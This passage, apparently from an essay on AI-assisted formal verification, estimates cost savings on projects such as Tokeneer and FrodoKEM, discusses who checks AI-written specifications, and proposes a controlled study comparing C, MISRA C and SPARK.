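These are 2025 systems, and newer ones would probably do better. The three rules also differ in importance. Changing a value's signedness is hazardous because it can turn −1 into 4,294,967,295, but a variable that never changes works the same whether or not it is marked constant. Copilot's poor score on that rule would therefore have had no effect on how its programs ran.

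Hatton's break-even point under the 2004 rules, where about 2.8 percent of edits introduce a fault, still applies when a model makes the corrections. A model might introduce faults less often than a programmer, or more often. An easy way to measure this would be to run the same tests before and after the clean-up and count the new failures.

### How much cheaper?

The possible saving depends on how much of a project AI takes over. If an activity accounts for a share s of the effort and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes cheaper by a factor of

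gain = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Writing and proving Tokeneer's core took 29 percent of the effort. Even if AI eliminated this work, the other 71 percent would remain, so productivity would rise by a factor of about 1.4 (1/0.71). The table extends the calculation to other activities. Its last column uses the 333 person-days that Tokeneer would have needed with a normal amount of system testing.

| Work that AI does for nothing | Share of Tokeneer's effort | Gain | Gain with normal testing |
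|---|---|---|---|
| Code and proof of the core | 29% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Also the support software and integration | 45% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Also the design of the core | 60% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Also the system specification | 72% | 3.6 | 2.3 |

SHOLIS, a much larger project, gives a similar result. If everything from detailed design to code proof and unit testing had been free, the project's cost would have fallen by a factor of 1.9.

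Philipp's estimate is far higher. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. The agents needed about six hours of supervision for a comparable version. That is a factor of 40, which Philipp lowers to 20 to allow for reviewing the work and building up the agents' instructions. The model fees for FrodoKEM and two other modules totaled 150 euros.

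His estimate is consistent with the table if the factor of 20 to 40 applies only to code and proof. That work is 29 percent of the effort, so doing it 20 times faster would make the whole project 1.38 times faster, and doing it 40 times faster would make the project 1.39 times faster. The difference between Philipp's low and high estimates would hardly matter on a project like Tokeneer.

Philipp describes the comparison as illustrative because it covers one task, one junior developer and one supervisor. But his abstract gives the range of 20 to 40 without that warning. If the figure spreads the way Lockheed's 80 percent did, later readers will probably see only the range. The supervisor's skill is also a confounder, since an experienced person who knows which proofs tend to fail may need far fewer hours than a beginner, with or without AI.

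The choice of tasks also helped. Standards bodies had already published the specifications for FrodoKEM's relatives and for SSH, and official test values and independent programs were available to check the results. Someone else had already paid for the work that took much of the effort on Tokeneer. For software that follows a public standard, the gain could be much larger than the table suggests. Developers of a new access-control system or aircraft display would have no such standard and would have to pay for the specification themselves.

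The table also underestimates the saving for projects that need very deep proof. If a project like seL4 spent 20 person-years on proof and 4 on everything else, free proof would cut its cost to a sixth. Projects that now do no proof may instead get a program with fewer kinds of fault for the same money, a benefit that a forecast of cost per line would not show.

### Who checks the specification?

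The larger gains in the table require the model to write the design and the specification as well. Somebody would still have to check that the specification describes what the customer wants. Suppose reviewing the design and specification takes a third as long as writing them did. On Tokeneer that would be 9 percent of the original effort, and the gain in the last row would fall from 3.6 times to 2.7 times.

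A third may be optimistic. Barnes and colleagues write that only the customer, or a capable representative, can check the step from everyday language to a formal specification. For Tokeneer, the NSA needed a few people who knew the problem and one who read Z fluently. They held one productive review by telephone, and the English text in the specification helped the reviewers a great deal. If a model writes a specification in minutes, the customer still needs as long to read it, and nobody may be available to explain why it was written that way.

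Kleppmann expects the hard part of verification to move from proof to specification. He suggests that AI could translate between formal notation and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but sees little evidence that it will soon help with modelling and specification, which he thinks are the greatest obstacles. His examples are models of human bodies and social media, which are far harder to specify than a door lock.

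Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking AI to criticise specifications, or to produce cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. Something like this worked on Tokeneer, where Woodcock's group wrote a second model independently of Praxis's and used it to find nine anomalous behaviours. A second version is more useful when it is independent of the first. Suppose each of two authors misreads a requirement 5 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread it at most 0.25 percent of the time. If half of each author's misreadings come from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous sentence or the same training data, both will misread it at least 2.5 percent of the time. Two copies of one model would probably share more misreadings than two firms would.

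The same applies to tests. Philipp warns that when an agent writes both the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can shape both, and the tests will still pass. The independent checks in his trial were official test values and programs written by other people, such as OpenSSH. Where such checks exist, a model can probably write much of the specification safely, since a serious misreading is likely to show up. Without them, the customer's review is the main defence, and the forecast should include its cost.

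### A study that could replace the old figures

AI makes controlled comparisons of languages much more practical. Two human teams are never equally skilled, and few customers will pay for the same program four times. The same model can write every version at low cost, so differences between programmers no longer affect the results.

Researchers could choose a set of realistic tasks and have agents build each one four times: in ordinary C, in C that passes a MISRA checker, in SPARK with a proof of absence of run-time errors, and in SPARK with contracts for what the program should do. People would still supervise the agents, so the researchers should assign them to versions at random and give each the same number of hours. Some tasks should be new and unpublished, because a model may have been trained on solutions to existing ones. The model will also have been trained on far more C than SPARK.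 That is a real disadvantage of SPARK today, but the result could change with the next model, so the researchers should repeat the study with the same tasks.

The agents should not see the acceptance tests or the reference specification that the judges use. Two teams would then search every version for the same number of hours, under a definition of a defect written beforehand. Where possible they should work on the running program, without knowing which language produced it. Two independent searches also give an estimate of what both missed. If one team finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is

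12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different defects, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if some defects are hard for everyone to find, but it is better than assuming the teams found them all. The researchers could check it by planting known faults in some versions and counting how many the searchers find.

Counting defects per task instead of per thousand lines would avoid the problems of contracts, copied code and different line counts in different languages. The number of tasks needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. With the Poisson model and the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), each language needs about

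n = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

tasks, where a and b are the average numbers of defects found per task in the two languages. If C leaves two and SPARK leaves one, about 24 tasks are enough. If the numbers are 0.5 and 0.25, it takes about 94. Clustered defects would raise both numbers. Most of the money would go on searching for defects, since the programs themselves would be cheap.

The cost record should include every human hour, from requirements and specification through review and repair, and fees for models, computing time and licences. It should also count attempts the agents abandoned and any exemptions from proof that the supervisors approved. A few months after delivery, the researchers should ask for the same change to every version and measure how long it takes, because proofs that took little work to write may need a lot of work to repair. They should register the plan before starting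 and publish the results for every task, including those where SPARK or MISRA C did worse than plain C.
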